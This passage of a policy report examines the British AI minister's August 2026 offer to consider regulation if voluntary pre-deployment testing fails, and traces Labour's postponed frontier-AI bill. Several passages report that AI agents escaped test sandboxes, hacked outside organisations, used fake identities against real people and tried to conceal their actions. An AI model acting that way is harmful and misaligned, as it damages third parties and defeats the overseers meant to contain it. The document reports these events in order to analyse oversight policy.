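# Britain's August 2026 warning that it may regulate AI if voluntary safety testing fails

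## Background: who oversees advanced AI in Britain

On 3 August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for artificial intelligence, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced AI models if its voluntary system for testing them no longer protected the public. Under that system OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies let a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examine new models before release, though no law requires them to. Britain has no general Act of Parliament on AI and, according to Sandle's Reuters report, no dedicated AI regulator. The government relies on existing authorities in fields such as competition, human rights, and health and safety.

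Narayan spoke a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. By early December Anthropic had reportedly released a model without giving it to AISI first, and the White House had reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, then changed its mind. A committee of MPs had called for legislation, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected mandatory testing.

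### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, meaning the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry. A handful of companies make them, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was one in the summer of 2026. The term is awkward to write into a rule because the models it covers change as newer ones overtake older ones. When the White House finished its framework for early government access that summer, the law firm TLT (2026) listed the definition of a frontier model among the questions still open.

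An *AI agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent told to repair a faulty program, for example, reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again, with nobody approving each step. Some commercial agents are small, specialised pieces of software, which is how Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes agents in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). But the agents that alarmed people in July 2026 ran on large general-purpose models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in one case agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment and onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done.

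*Pre-deployment testing* means that an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. For example, AISI might spend the weeks before a launch testing how well a new model can hack.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. If a company's engineers let an unreleased model write and run the company's own code, that is internal deployment. The two terms fit together badly, because "deployment" in "pre-deployment testing" means release to the public. A model can pass through months of internal deployment before an outside tester sees it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), counted weak controls on this stage among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. (The committee, under its Labour chair Liam Byrne, is the BIST Committee for short.)

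An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are public, so anyone can run or alter it. The AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters to it after release, but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so any check on it has to come before publication.

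### Agreements, existing powers and statutes

Suppose a company has finished a model that can break into corporate networks, and plans to release it on Monday.

Under a voluntary agreement, AISI can test a company's model because the company has given permission. If the company withdraws that permission, AISI can object and ministers can complain publicly, but nobody can impose a legal penalty.

A regulator can use its existing powers to demand documents, open an investigation or fine the company, but only when the matter falls under the law it enforces. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, enforces data protection law, so it could ask whose personal data went into the model. Its remit does not cover whether the model should go on sale at all, given what it can do to a network.

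A new statute could settle that question. Parliament could require developers to hand over the model, empower a public body to delay its release, and set a fine for noncompliance. Labour promised binding rules of roughly this kind in 2024 but has not introduced a bill.

An Act can also let ministers write detailed rules later without passing another Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they had not used this power as of mid-October 2026. Its focus on illegal content makes it a poor match for the company in the example, whose model produces nothing illegal until someone uses it to attack a network.

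### What existing regulators can and cannot reach

The government's general policy is to regulate AI "at the point of use". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written parliamentary answers, includes one in which Narayan lists data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the rules that already apply to AI systems. In another answer in the same record, from April 2026, he explained that because AI is a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications, the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated where people use them. This makes sense because an AI tool that reads X-rays and one that approves mortgages raise different problems, which the people who already supervise hospitals and banks are better placed to spot. In December, Reynolds still described the system as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain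 Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators whose remits involve AI. Oversight becomes difficult when the concern is the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can act against a company that trains a model on medical records without a lawful basis, or against a shop whose chatbot leaks customers' addresses. A model's ability to find unknown flaws in banking software involves no personal data, so the office has nothing to investigate until someone uses that ability to steal personal data.

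Competition law has a similar limit. The Competition and Markets Authority can examine a merger between two AI developers, or act against a dominant one that shuts out rivals. It cannot use competition law against a model merely because the model is dangerous, since dangerous products can also be sold in a competitive market.

The Health and Safety Executive comes closest to dealing with physical danger, and it can pursue an employer whose AI-guided machine injures a worker. But its work centres on employers' duties in the workplace. It does not license software, and a model that could help someone design a pathogen falls well outside that focus.

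An exchange in the House of Commons, which Westminster Brief reproduces from the official record, shows the same limit in practice. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that a number of those instances were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Both had a point, because the government could enforce the law once the images existed, but AISI had no legal power to stop a model's release.

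In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them. Several regulators, however, had told the committee that their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources, more than a lack of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But the inquiry was about human rights, where much of the harm comes from uses of AI that the regulators' laws already cover. More staff would help with a biased hiring tool, but it is harder to see how they would help with an unreleased frontier model, which no regulator has a general right to inspect.

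The point-of-use approach is especially poorly suited to the July incidents, because the models did their hacking during the developers' own tests, with no customer involved.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI examines the models themselves. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the then technology secretary announced a new name, telling MPs that it better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). AISI tests models before and after release, does its own research, and advises ministers. Narayan told Reuters that it had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same. This leaves out Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models. AISI has no powers of compulsion,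 so if it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company decides what to do. The BIST Committee said that AISI "is not a regulator". It warned that under a voluntary system a company may keep a new model from AISI until launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when AISI disagrees with it about safety.

### The change of government in July 2026

Until July 2026, AISI and Narayan both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, with Labour still in power, and abolished the department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop describes how its work was split three ways. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business,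 Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Reynolds. Digital matters went to the culture department. AI went to the centre of government, meaning the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Burnham promoted Narayan on the same day from parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister, to minister of state for AI. The new post lets him attend cabinet without being a full member. Reuters described him as elevated to the cabinet, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote, more exactly, that he "will attend Cabinet".

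His job spans two departments. According to his official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, AISI and AI strategy fall under his Cabinet Office work, while "AI policy" falls under BIST. This split between testing and policy probably explains why Reynolds, the senior minister at BIST, was the one who spoke about an AI law in December, and why Byrne's committee, which scrutinises BIST, took up frontier AI.

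AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office. The government announced the move in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, and the GOV.UK entry for the AI Security Institute confirms it. AISI's own website still described it as part of the abolished department in late October, when AISI posted *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026).

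A separate AI Taskforce, led by the former science minister Lord Vallance, works from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It focuses mainly on growth and public services, and does not test models.

Dunlop thinks the whole reorganisation was a mistake. She argues that the old department could consider AI alongside the rest of digital policy, whereas the new minister has two departments behind him and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services. She worries mostly about coordination and getting civil servants to use AI. The effect on AISI is less clear, since it moved closer to the prime minister but gained no legal powers. The reorganisation also affected existing regulation. *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, the first report on the change in the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business, could not yet name the department that would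 sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- 8 July: Narayan, still a junior minister, gives evidence to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).
- 20 July: Burnham becomes prime minister and appoints Narayan minister for AI.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in.
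- 22 July: The government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, in incidents that TLT dates back to April.
- 2 August: Transparency duties under the EU AI Act take effect.
- 3 August: Reuters publishes its interview with Narayan.
- 4 September: The chair of the Commons science committee asks Narayan for an update after the OpenAI incident, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
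- 9 September: Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic has left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time.
- 14 September: The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a new regulator.
- 23 September: In a letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) keeps "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
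- 25 September: Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models from British testers.
- 11 October: The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).
- 13 October: The BIST Committee opens its inquiry with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four AI companies and AISI, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).
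- 23 October: AISI publishes *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on an attack that Mythos 5 attempted against real people during AISI's own tests in July.
- 18 November: The BIST Committee publishes *Guardrails for growth*.
- 6 December: Reynolds rejects mandatory outside testing; a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, he tells the BBC, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

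## What the AI minister said in August 2026

Reuters published its interview with Narayan on Monday 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure and four days after Anthropic's. The report is short and includes few of his own words. Other outlets picked up the condition about voluntary testing no longer protecting the public, which is Sandle's paraphrase. Narayan himself said, more loosely, that if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time", and if it "feels like" regulation might help, "of course, we will look at it".

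Narayan said he cared about outcomes, above all protecting the public, and did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". By "mechanism" he seems to have meant the way the government gets to examine models before release, whether by agreement or by law. So he treated legislation as one tool among several, which the government might use if the present one stopped working. He did not say that Britain needed a law or that anyone was drafting one.

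Narayan defended the present tool by citing AISI's access to models, which he said only the United States could match. His claim covers only access before release, so it is consistent with other governments testing models that are already on sale. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, counts at least ten similar bodies besides the American one, including those in Kenya and Canada, and TLT notes that Australia's has begun testing frontier systems. But access before release doesn't guarantee enough time to test a model properly, as an MP had put to him a month earlier.

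### The same offer in July

The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the earlier exchange, at a hearing on 8 July. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained pre-release access through a statute. He said Britain was also the only country besides the United States with access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited "state capacity", meaning roughly that AISI is good enough at testing for the companies to want to work with it, and asked why anyone would replace a method that was working. He added that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, which might be "a helpful improvement" at some point.

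Maynard was not satisfied, saying that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. But he also called Britain's access "very tenuous". He meant this as a reason for caution, because changing the method might lose Britain that access, the argument the government would rely on in December. It is at least as good a reason to want access that doesn't depend on goodwill.

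Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop the release of these models. Narayan agreed, and said it could not stop capable Chinese models either. He doubted that stopping models was a "tractable pathway", and thought the country should focus on withstanding the risks. If he still believed this in August, the regulation he had in mind was probably a duty to submit models for testing, without a power to block their release.

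There was therefore little new in the August interview. Narayan had been more specific about the law in July, when he discussed a statutory footing for pre-deployment testing, whereas he spoke to Reuters of "regulation" in general. The claim about access had changed slightly. In July it was that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" of three named companies in recent generations. In August it was that AISI had access to almost every frontier model from the West, which covers more companies but allows for gaps. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), published on 6 August, relied on the July hearing alone to report that Britain had not ruled out compulsory testing.

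The same sentence carried more weight in August than it had in July. In July Narayan was a junior minister answering a hypothetical question about what might go wrong. By August he attended cabinet, and two of the companies whose cooperation he had praised had admitted that their models had hacked outsiders.

According to TLT, the minister also told the Financial Times that the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would use regulation to address AI's "material risks" to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. That is firmer than anything he said in the Reuters interview. But the measures TLT then describes include a law to stop important AI companies being sold abroad and procurement rules that favour British hardware, so the remark is weak evidence that a law on testing was coming.

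### Narayan on AISI's own incident

The interview appeared on 3 August, six days after the AI Security Institute (AISI) declared a security incident of its own and one day before the public heard about it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI published the report late on Tuesday 4 August, according to AFP's *How AI model used fake identities to target real people* (2026). Narayan may have known about the incident at the time of the interview, since AISI already answered to him, but Sandle's article does not mention it.

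In August AISI itself presented the incident as an argument for testing, describing it in its report as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". An OpenAI spokesperson told AFP that independent testing was "essential". AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available for comment.

Narayan gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), on 7 September, three days after the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to him about the OpenAI incident. He treated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases together and blamed poor containment. He wrote that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". AISI was now restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and strengthening its sandboxes,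 the sealed environments in which agents run.

He came closest to saying that testing must go on when he stated that "the work of the AI Security Institute continues". But AISI had by then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, explains that it paused them after the incident and could resume most of its testing only that week. The pause was sensible, but it left Britain's voluntary system without some of its most important tests for almost two months.

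Narayan told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions, and concluded that the risk was not confined to those with weak defences. This is hard to reconcile with TLT's report that Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and unsecured access points, though both can be true if the standards are low.

In the statement, Narayan also came close to setting a condition for government action. He wrote that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, the result could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security". But his response consisted of money, guidance and cyber security rules. It included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government team for responding to incidents with AI agents. He also promised to consider whether official cyber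 security codes should cover autonomous systems more fully, but he did not repeat the offer to look at regulating the models themselves.

### What would count as failure

Narayan named no threshold, deadline or bill. He also left the judgement to ministers, saying "we" would look at regulation when it "feels like" it might help. AISI can advise them, and committees of MPs can embarrass them, but nobody outside the government could declare that the condition had been met. A firmer promise, which anyone could have checked, might have said that ministers would publish a bill if any company released a frontier model without giving AISI a month to test it.

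Still, a company refusing AISI access to a new model would fit his words better than some other events would, although the interview did not cover this case. In July, Narayan said he wanted Britain to be "pretty much the best place in the world" for assessing models and their risks before deployment, and he defended voluntary agreements by arguing that they achieved this. If a company refused access, that argument would no longer hold, at least for that company's models. He did not say whether one refusal would count as failure or whether several companies would have to withdraw.

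Voluntary testing could also be said to fail if AISI got access and found nothing alarming, but the model later turned out to be dangerous. Narayan's words give this reading the least support. Mythos 5 is fairly close to an example. AISI had tested it before the July incident, and its agents' behaviour still went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". But AISI itself caught the behaviour, in a version of the model that no customer could buy, with its cyber classifiers (the filters that block dangerous hacking requests) switched off. The government could count that as a success for testing. When a test does miss something, the obvious remedy is a better test or more time for it. A legal duty would help only if the company had withheld something or rushed the testers, as Maynard suspected had happened with the compressed window.

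The remaining possibility is that members of the public come to harm. This is closest to Sandle's paraphrase and to Narayan's stated priority. If harm has to come first, the July incidents did not meet the condition, because AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems but nobody reported injuries or catastrophic damage. Yet a system can fail to protect people before anyone gets hurt. ITPro's *Reports*, an article of 4 August, used this looser sense and described regulation as an option only if public safety was at risk. Public safety was arguably at risk already, given the government's own account of what these models could do.

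Taken alone, the interview suggests that the trigger for regulation would be harm to the public, or a serious risk of it. Read with the July evidence, it more strongly suggests that the trigger would be a company refusing access to a model, because access was the only concrete result Narayan offered as proof that the system worked. A refusal is also the only one of these events that is easy to observe. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model in September, only a month after the interview, and no bill followed.

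The disclosures that prompted the question do not fit the condition well. All the hacking happened during tests, some of them run by AISI itself, so a law that only required companies to submit models to AISI before release would not have prevented any of it. Rules on how to contain a model during testing might have prevented it.

### First reactions

Some of the coverage made the offer sound more definite than it was. ITPro wrote that Narayan would consider regulation "to force testing before deployment", which is a reasonable guess at his meaning but goes beyond his quoted words. TLT's client newsletter said he had put frontier models "on notice". eWeek was more careful, noting that Britain had not announced mandatory testing. It added that a legal requirement would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and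 network access. The July incidents involved agents, so a rule covering only the model could miss much of the danger.

The Information Commissioner's Office told Reuters that it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and "monitoring developments closely". ITPro saw no sign of a crackdown, because the office had said the month before that it wanted to give AI developers temporary relief from parts of data protection law.

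After AISI's disclosure on 4 August, much of the discussion moved from the companies to the testers. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, had called for real-time oversight of AI systems and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Ciaran Martin, the centre's founding head, called the existing way of testing "indefensible" in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* and praised AISI for promising to change it. He thought the real-world harm was negligible, but he wanted rules, and eventually laws, that make whoever owns an AI agent responsible for what it does. Unlike compulsory testing, this would let a company release what it liked and hold it liable afterwards, which works better for harms like a hacked website than for harms like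 a pandemic.

Henrys, in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*, quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit that studies AI's dangers, as saying that Anthropic did not have "as good a handle on their models as they think". On 25 August Kahn argued that AISI deserved far more scrutiny. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, had helped to conceive the institute in 2023, and Kahn expected him to have more influence than his predecessors now that it sat in the Cabinet Office.

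Oli Ritchie, a Labour supporter who writes about AI policy, had already argued against the position Narayan defended in the interview. His essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was apparently written before Burnham took office, so it is not a reply to Narayan, but it deals directly with the idea of waiting until voluntary testing fails. Ritchie argues that a voluntary regime may work well while the stakes are low and break down just when the country needs it. Companies currently get a useful free service from AISI, but he says they have less reason to submit their models as the models become more dangerous, partly because a warning from AISI could later help someone sue them for negligence.

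Ritchie wants a regulator for the most powerful models, with mandatory testing before release, in addition to the existing rules on how people use AI. He compares this to car law, which covers both how people drive and whether the car has seatbelts. Only the developer can fix some faults, such as a model that starts sexual conversations with children or helps someone make a biological weapon. It is also simpler to demand a fix from a handful of developers than from the thousands of businesses that use their models. He thinks AISI is excellent at warning of dangers, but that Britain also needs a way to contain them.

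He takes seriously the worry that companies would tell AISI less if a regulator might use the information against them. He would keep the two bodies separate and limit what they share, as he says Britain already does in financial services. This would protect what companies volunteer to AISI, but it has a drawback he does not discuss. If AISI found something alarming in a model, the limits could keep the finding from the one body with the power to act on it, unless the regulator ran its own tests.

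## The AI law that Labour promised, 2024 to 2026

Much of what Ritchie wants was once Labour policy. In opposition, the party planned to turn the voluntary arrangements for testing frontier models into law, and it won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies that make them. The government then postponed the law for two years, and by August 2026 Narayan was offering only to "look at" regulation.

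### From a voluntary code to a statutory one

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science secretary, described an early version of the plan around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. According to Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*, he wanted companies working on frontier AI to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them under independent oversight, and protect them with strong information security. The Conservative government preferred a voluntary agreement, and at the summit companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to co-operate on testing advanced models before and after release.

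In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reports that he thought politicians had been too slow to see what social media was doing to young people, and wanted to act sooner on AI. Companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate, found the plans laudable at first sight but thought they needed much more work to avoid discouraging investment.

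On the BBC, Kyle mainly described a duty to disclose, which is weaker than a duty to give access. A company could hand over all its own test results without letting the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, run any tests itself. "Independent oversight" might have closed that gap, but the phrase could mean anything from a government team attacking the model to an auditor reading the paperwork.

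Kyle repeated the promise at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying that Labour would put the institute "on a statutory footing" and require the frontier companies to release their safety data. He said he did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, and that the law would keep its standards in place and require companies entering the market to meet them too.

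In its manifesto, published the same month, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour made clear which companies it meant to regulate, but not what the rules would require them to do.

### The King's Speech of 2024

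At the opening of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads out the laws that the government plans to introduce. On 17 July 2024, thirteen days after the election, the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names no bill after this sentence, although it names one in brackets after the previous sentence, on workers' rights.

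The law firm Osborne Clarke guessed that either the legislation was not ready or the government wanted to consult further, because ministers disagreed or had not decided how to settle the harder questions. Donald Trump is very unlikely to have been the reason, since he did not win back the presidency until November. Most later accounts of the delay nevertheless focus on Washington.

In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government confirmed that it would still legislate in line with the manifesto and put the institute on a statutory footing. On 26 July Kyle, by then technology secretary, promised to launch a consultation "shortly".

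By the end of the year the plan was fairly definite. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November that the bill would come in the current session of Parliament, Tech Monitor reported. He said the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element. The bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which is part of the state but has some independence from ministers. Computing reported that he assured technology companies it would not be a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds their own provisions. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, also described the bill as a way to make existing commitments binding and the government's institute independent.

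On 21 November a minister told the House of Lords that the requirements would fall on "the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models" and would build on the commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In the same debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the minister ruled out new rules for businesses that only use AI tools, leaving them to their existing regulators. In December Kyle told lawmakers that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the code became law, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*.

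The bill was modest when ministers were surest of it. It would have required companies to keep doing what they had already agreed to do. That requirement would have mattered in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly released a model without giving it to AISI first.

### The delays of 2025

Observers had expected the bill before Christmas 2024, but in February 2025 reports emerged that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* gave more detail about the contents than Kyle had, saying that the bill would have required companies to provide their models to the institute for testing. That went well beyond the sharing of test data that Kyle had described a year earlier.

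These reports attributed the delay to American politics. Computing reported fears of a backlash from the new administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment in AI, particularly by American companies. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described the delay as an attempt to please the Trump camp. It also reported that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, was worried about the influence of public statements by JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk. Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in a speech at the Paris AI summit that month.

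These articles seem to rest on the same few unnamed Labour sources, who had spoken to the Guardian, so they may not be independent confirmations of the story. It is still plausible, because Kyle was promising a bill in December, there was no sign of one by February, and the main change in between was the government in Washington. Britain also declined to sign the declaration that some 60 countries signed in Paris. But no minister publicly gave fear of Trump as the reason.

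Commentators went further than the sources did in explaining the delay. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* lists it among manoeuvres meant to align Britain with Washington and avoid tariffs. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, two academics, suspected in the New Statesman (2025) that "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow" was behind it. Neither piece reports anything from inside the government, so both are best read as informed guesses.

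On the record, ministers gave milder reasons for the delay, which included growth but not Trump. On 29 April 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the government remained committed to legislation but was still refining it, so that it would be proportionate and "incentivise investment and innovation". He said a consultation would start later that year.

Vallance also described the scope differently. In an exchange recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the legislation would leave alone anything that existing regulators could handle. It would deal with artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) and "the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI". Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that the government was saving the bill for more advanced technology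 than anyone had expected it to cover. This goes slightly further than Vallance did, since "cutting-edge AI" could include models already on the market. Still, the emphasis had moved from existing companies to future systems, and governments are under less pressure to legislate quickly for technology that doesn't exist yet.

In June the bill was delayed again, by at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which relays another Guardian report, attributes the delay to Kyle's wish for a more extensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. The creative industries had been pressing ministers to protect their work and to make technology companies more open about the information they held. The new plan was close to the Christmas tree bill that Kyle had ruled out. Rules on testing concern a few companies and one government institute, but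 copyright sets all the creative industries against the whole AI industry, so combining the two probably delayed the simpler rules on testing.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had been campaigning for AI legislation, asked on 21 July when the consultation would appear. Vallance said it was in preparation but gave no date. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, because the technology was advancing rapidly and Britain needed to work with the United States and the EU, which itself seemed to want changes to its AI Act. He added that even the best regulation would need to change as AI advanced. This rather weakens the case for waiting, because a two-year delay does not make a law much more durable if it will need revising anyway.

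The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones reminded Vallance that the technology secretary had described harms from AI-assisted hacking and fraud in February as "happening right now". Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent and pointed to the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill, none of which requires a company to let anyone test a frontier model.

Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, said that Google and other companies had promised not to release frontier models without a safety card, a document explaining who had tested the model and how. He said Google had broken that promise in March by releasing Gemini 2.5 without one, and asked whether this added to the pressure for a statutory basis. Vallance praised AISI's work with the companies but did not say what happens when a company breaks a voluntary promise.

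### Only "where needed"

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the technology department in September 2025. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, responded to the appointment in PoliticsHome's *Stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), writing that the department had produced neither a bill nor a consultation. When Olney had asked in writing for the date of a consultation on frontier AI, she had received a general statement about well-designed regulation. She also quoted Kyle's warning, from a year earlier, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

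In a Commons debate on 10 December, Anneliese Dodds asked Narayan, a junior minister in Kendall's department, for a timeline and whether the bill would include mandatory evaluations of frontier models before release. He answered that the government did "not speculate on legislation". According to Parallel Parliament, he added that he would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation" ahead of "any legislation". Vallance had said in July that the government would launch a consultation, but by December it was no longer certain that there would be one.

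The government made its new position explicit in a written answer on 5 March 2026. Asked by an MP how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI systems, Narayan described AISI's research on the subject and wrote that ministers would "legislate on AI where needed", on the basis of evidence "where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament.

This reversed Labour's position of 2024, when it had treated the lack of binding rules as reason enough to write some. Now someone had to show that the lack was causing harm. It is hard to say what evidence would have satisfied ministers, because the most obvious gap was that no one could legally compel a company to submit a model, and showing that needed no research. Colville's example, which suggested that companies might break their promises, had not persuaded the government either.

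The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, came almost two years after the first and contained no AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, lists cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition among the subjects that did get bills, and notes that Keir Starmer was then facing the hardest political test of his time as prime minister. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the government had chosen to address AI through reforms to particular sectors.

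The main measure on AI, in the Regulating for Growth Bill, was nearly the opposite of Labour's 2024 pledge to make testing a duty. It would give businesses the freedom to try out new products in "sandboxes", which are unrelated to the sandboxes in which AISI runs agents. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, describes them as letting companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions. Industry groups welcomed this but complained that the rules were still unclear, while others worried about weaker safeguards and less scrutiny by Parliament.

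The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had explored compulsory pre-deployment testing, and that the work lapsed in his last months in office. If so, its absence from the King's Speech did not mean that the government had rejected the idea. But exploring a measure is well short of deciding on it, and Burnham inherited no bill.

### The August offer beside the 2024 pledge

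The companies Labour proposed to regulate hardly changed between the manifesto and Narayan's interview, but almost every other part of its position weakened. In 2024 Labour said it would introduce binding regulation, and by the end of that year it was planning a bill with a fairly clear purpose. Narayan's warning in August 2026 left open what any regulation would require. It was slightly more concrete than the March statement about serious gaps, because it linked legislation to the outcome of voluntary testing.

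Kyle and Narayan agreed that voluntary testing worked. In November 2024 Kyle took that as a reason to put the agreements into law, so that the companies could not drop them later and new companies could not ignore them, but in July 2026 Narayan took it as a reason to leave them as they were for the time being. Under Narayan's approach, Britain would start writing the law after the companies had stopped co-operating, when it had the least time. It would have to begin more or less from the consultation that Kyle promised in July 2024, on a subject that Vallance thought it would be very wrong to rush.

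## How voluntary testing works

The bill Labour planned in 2024 would have held companies to promises about testing that they had already made at two international summits and in separate agreements with AISI. The summit promises in particular are looser than the word "commitment" suggests.

### The promises

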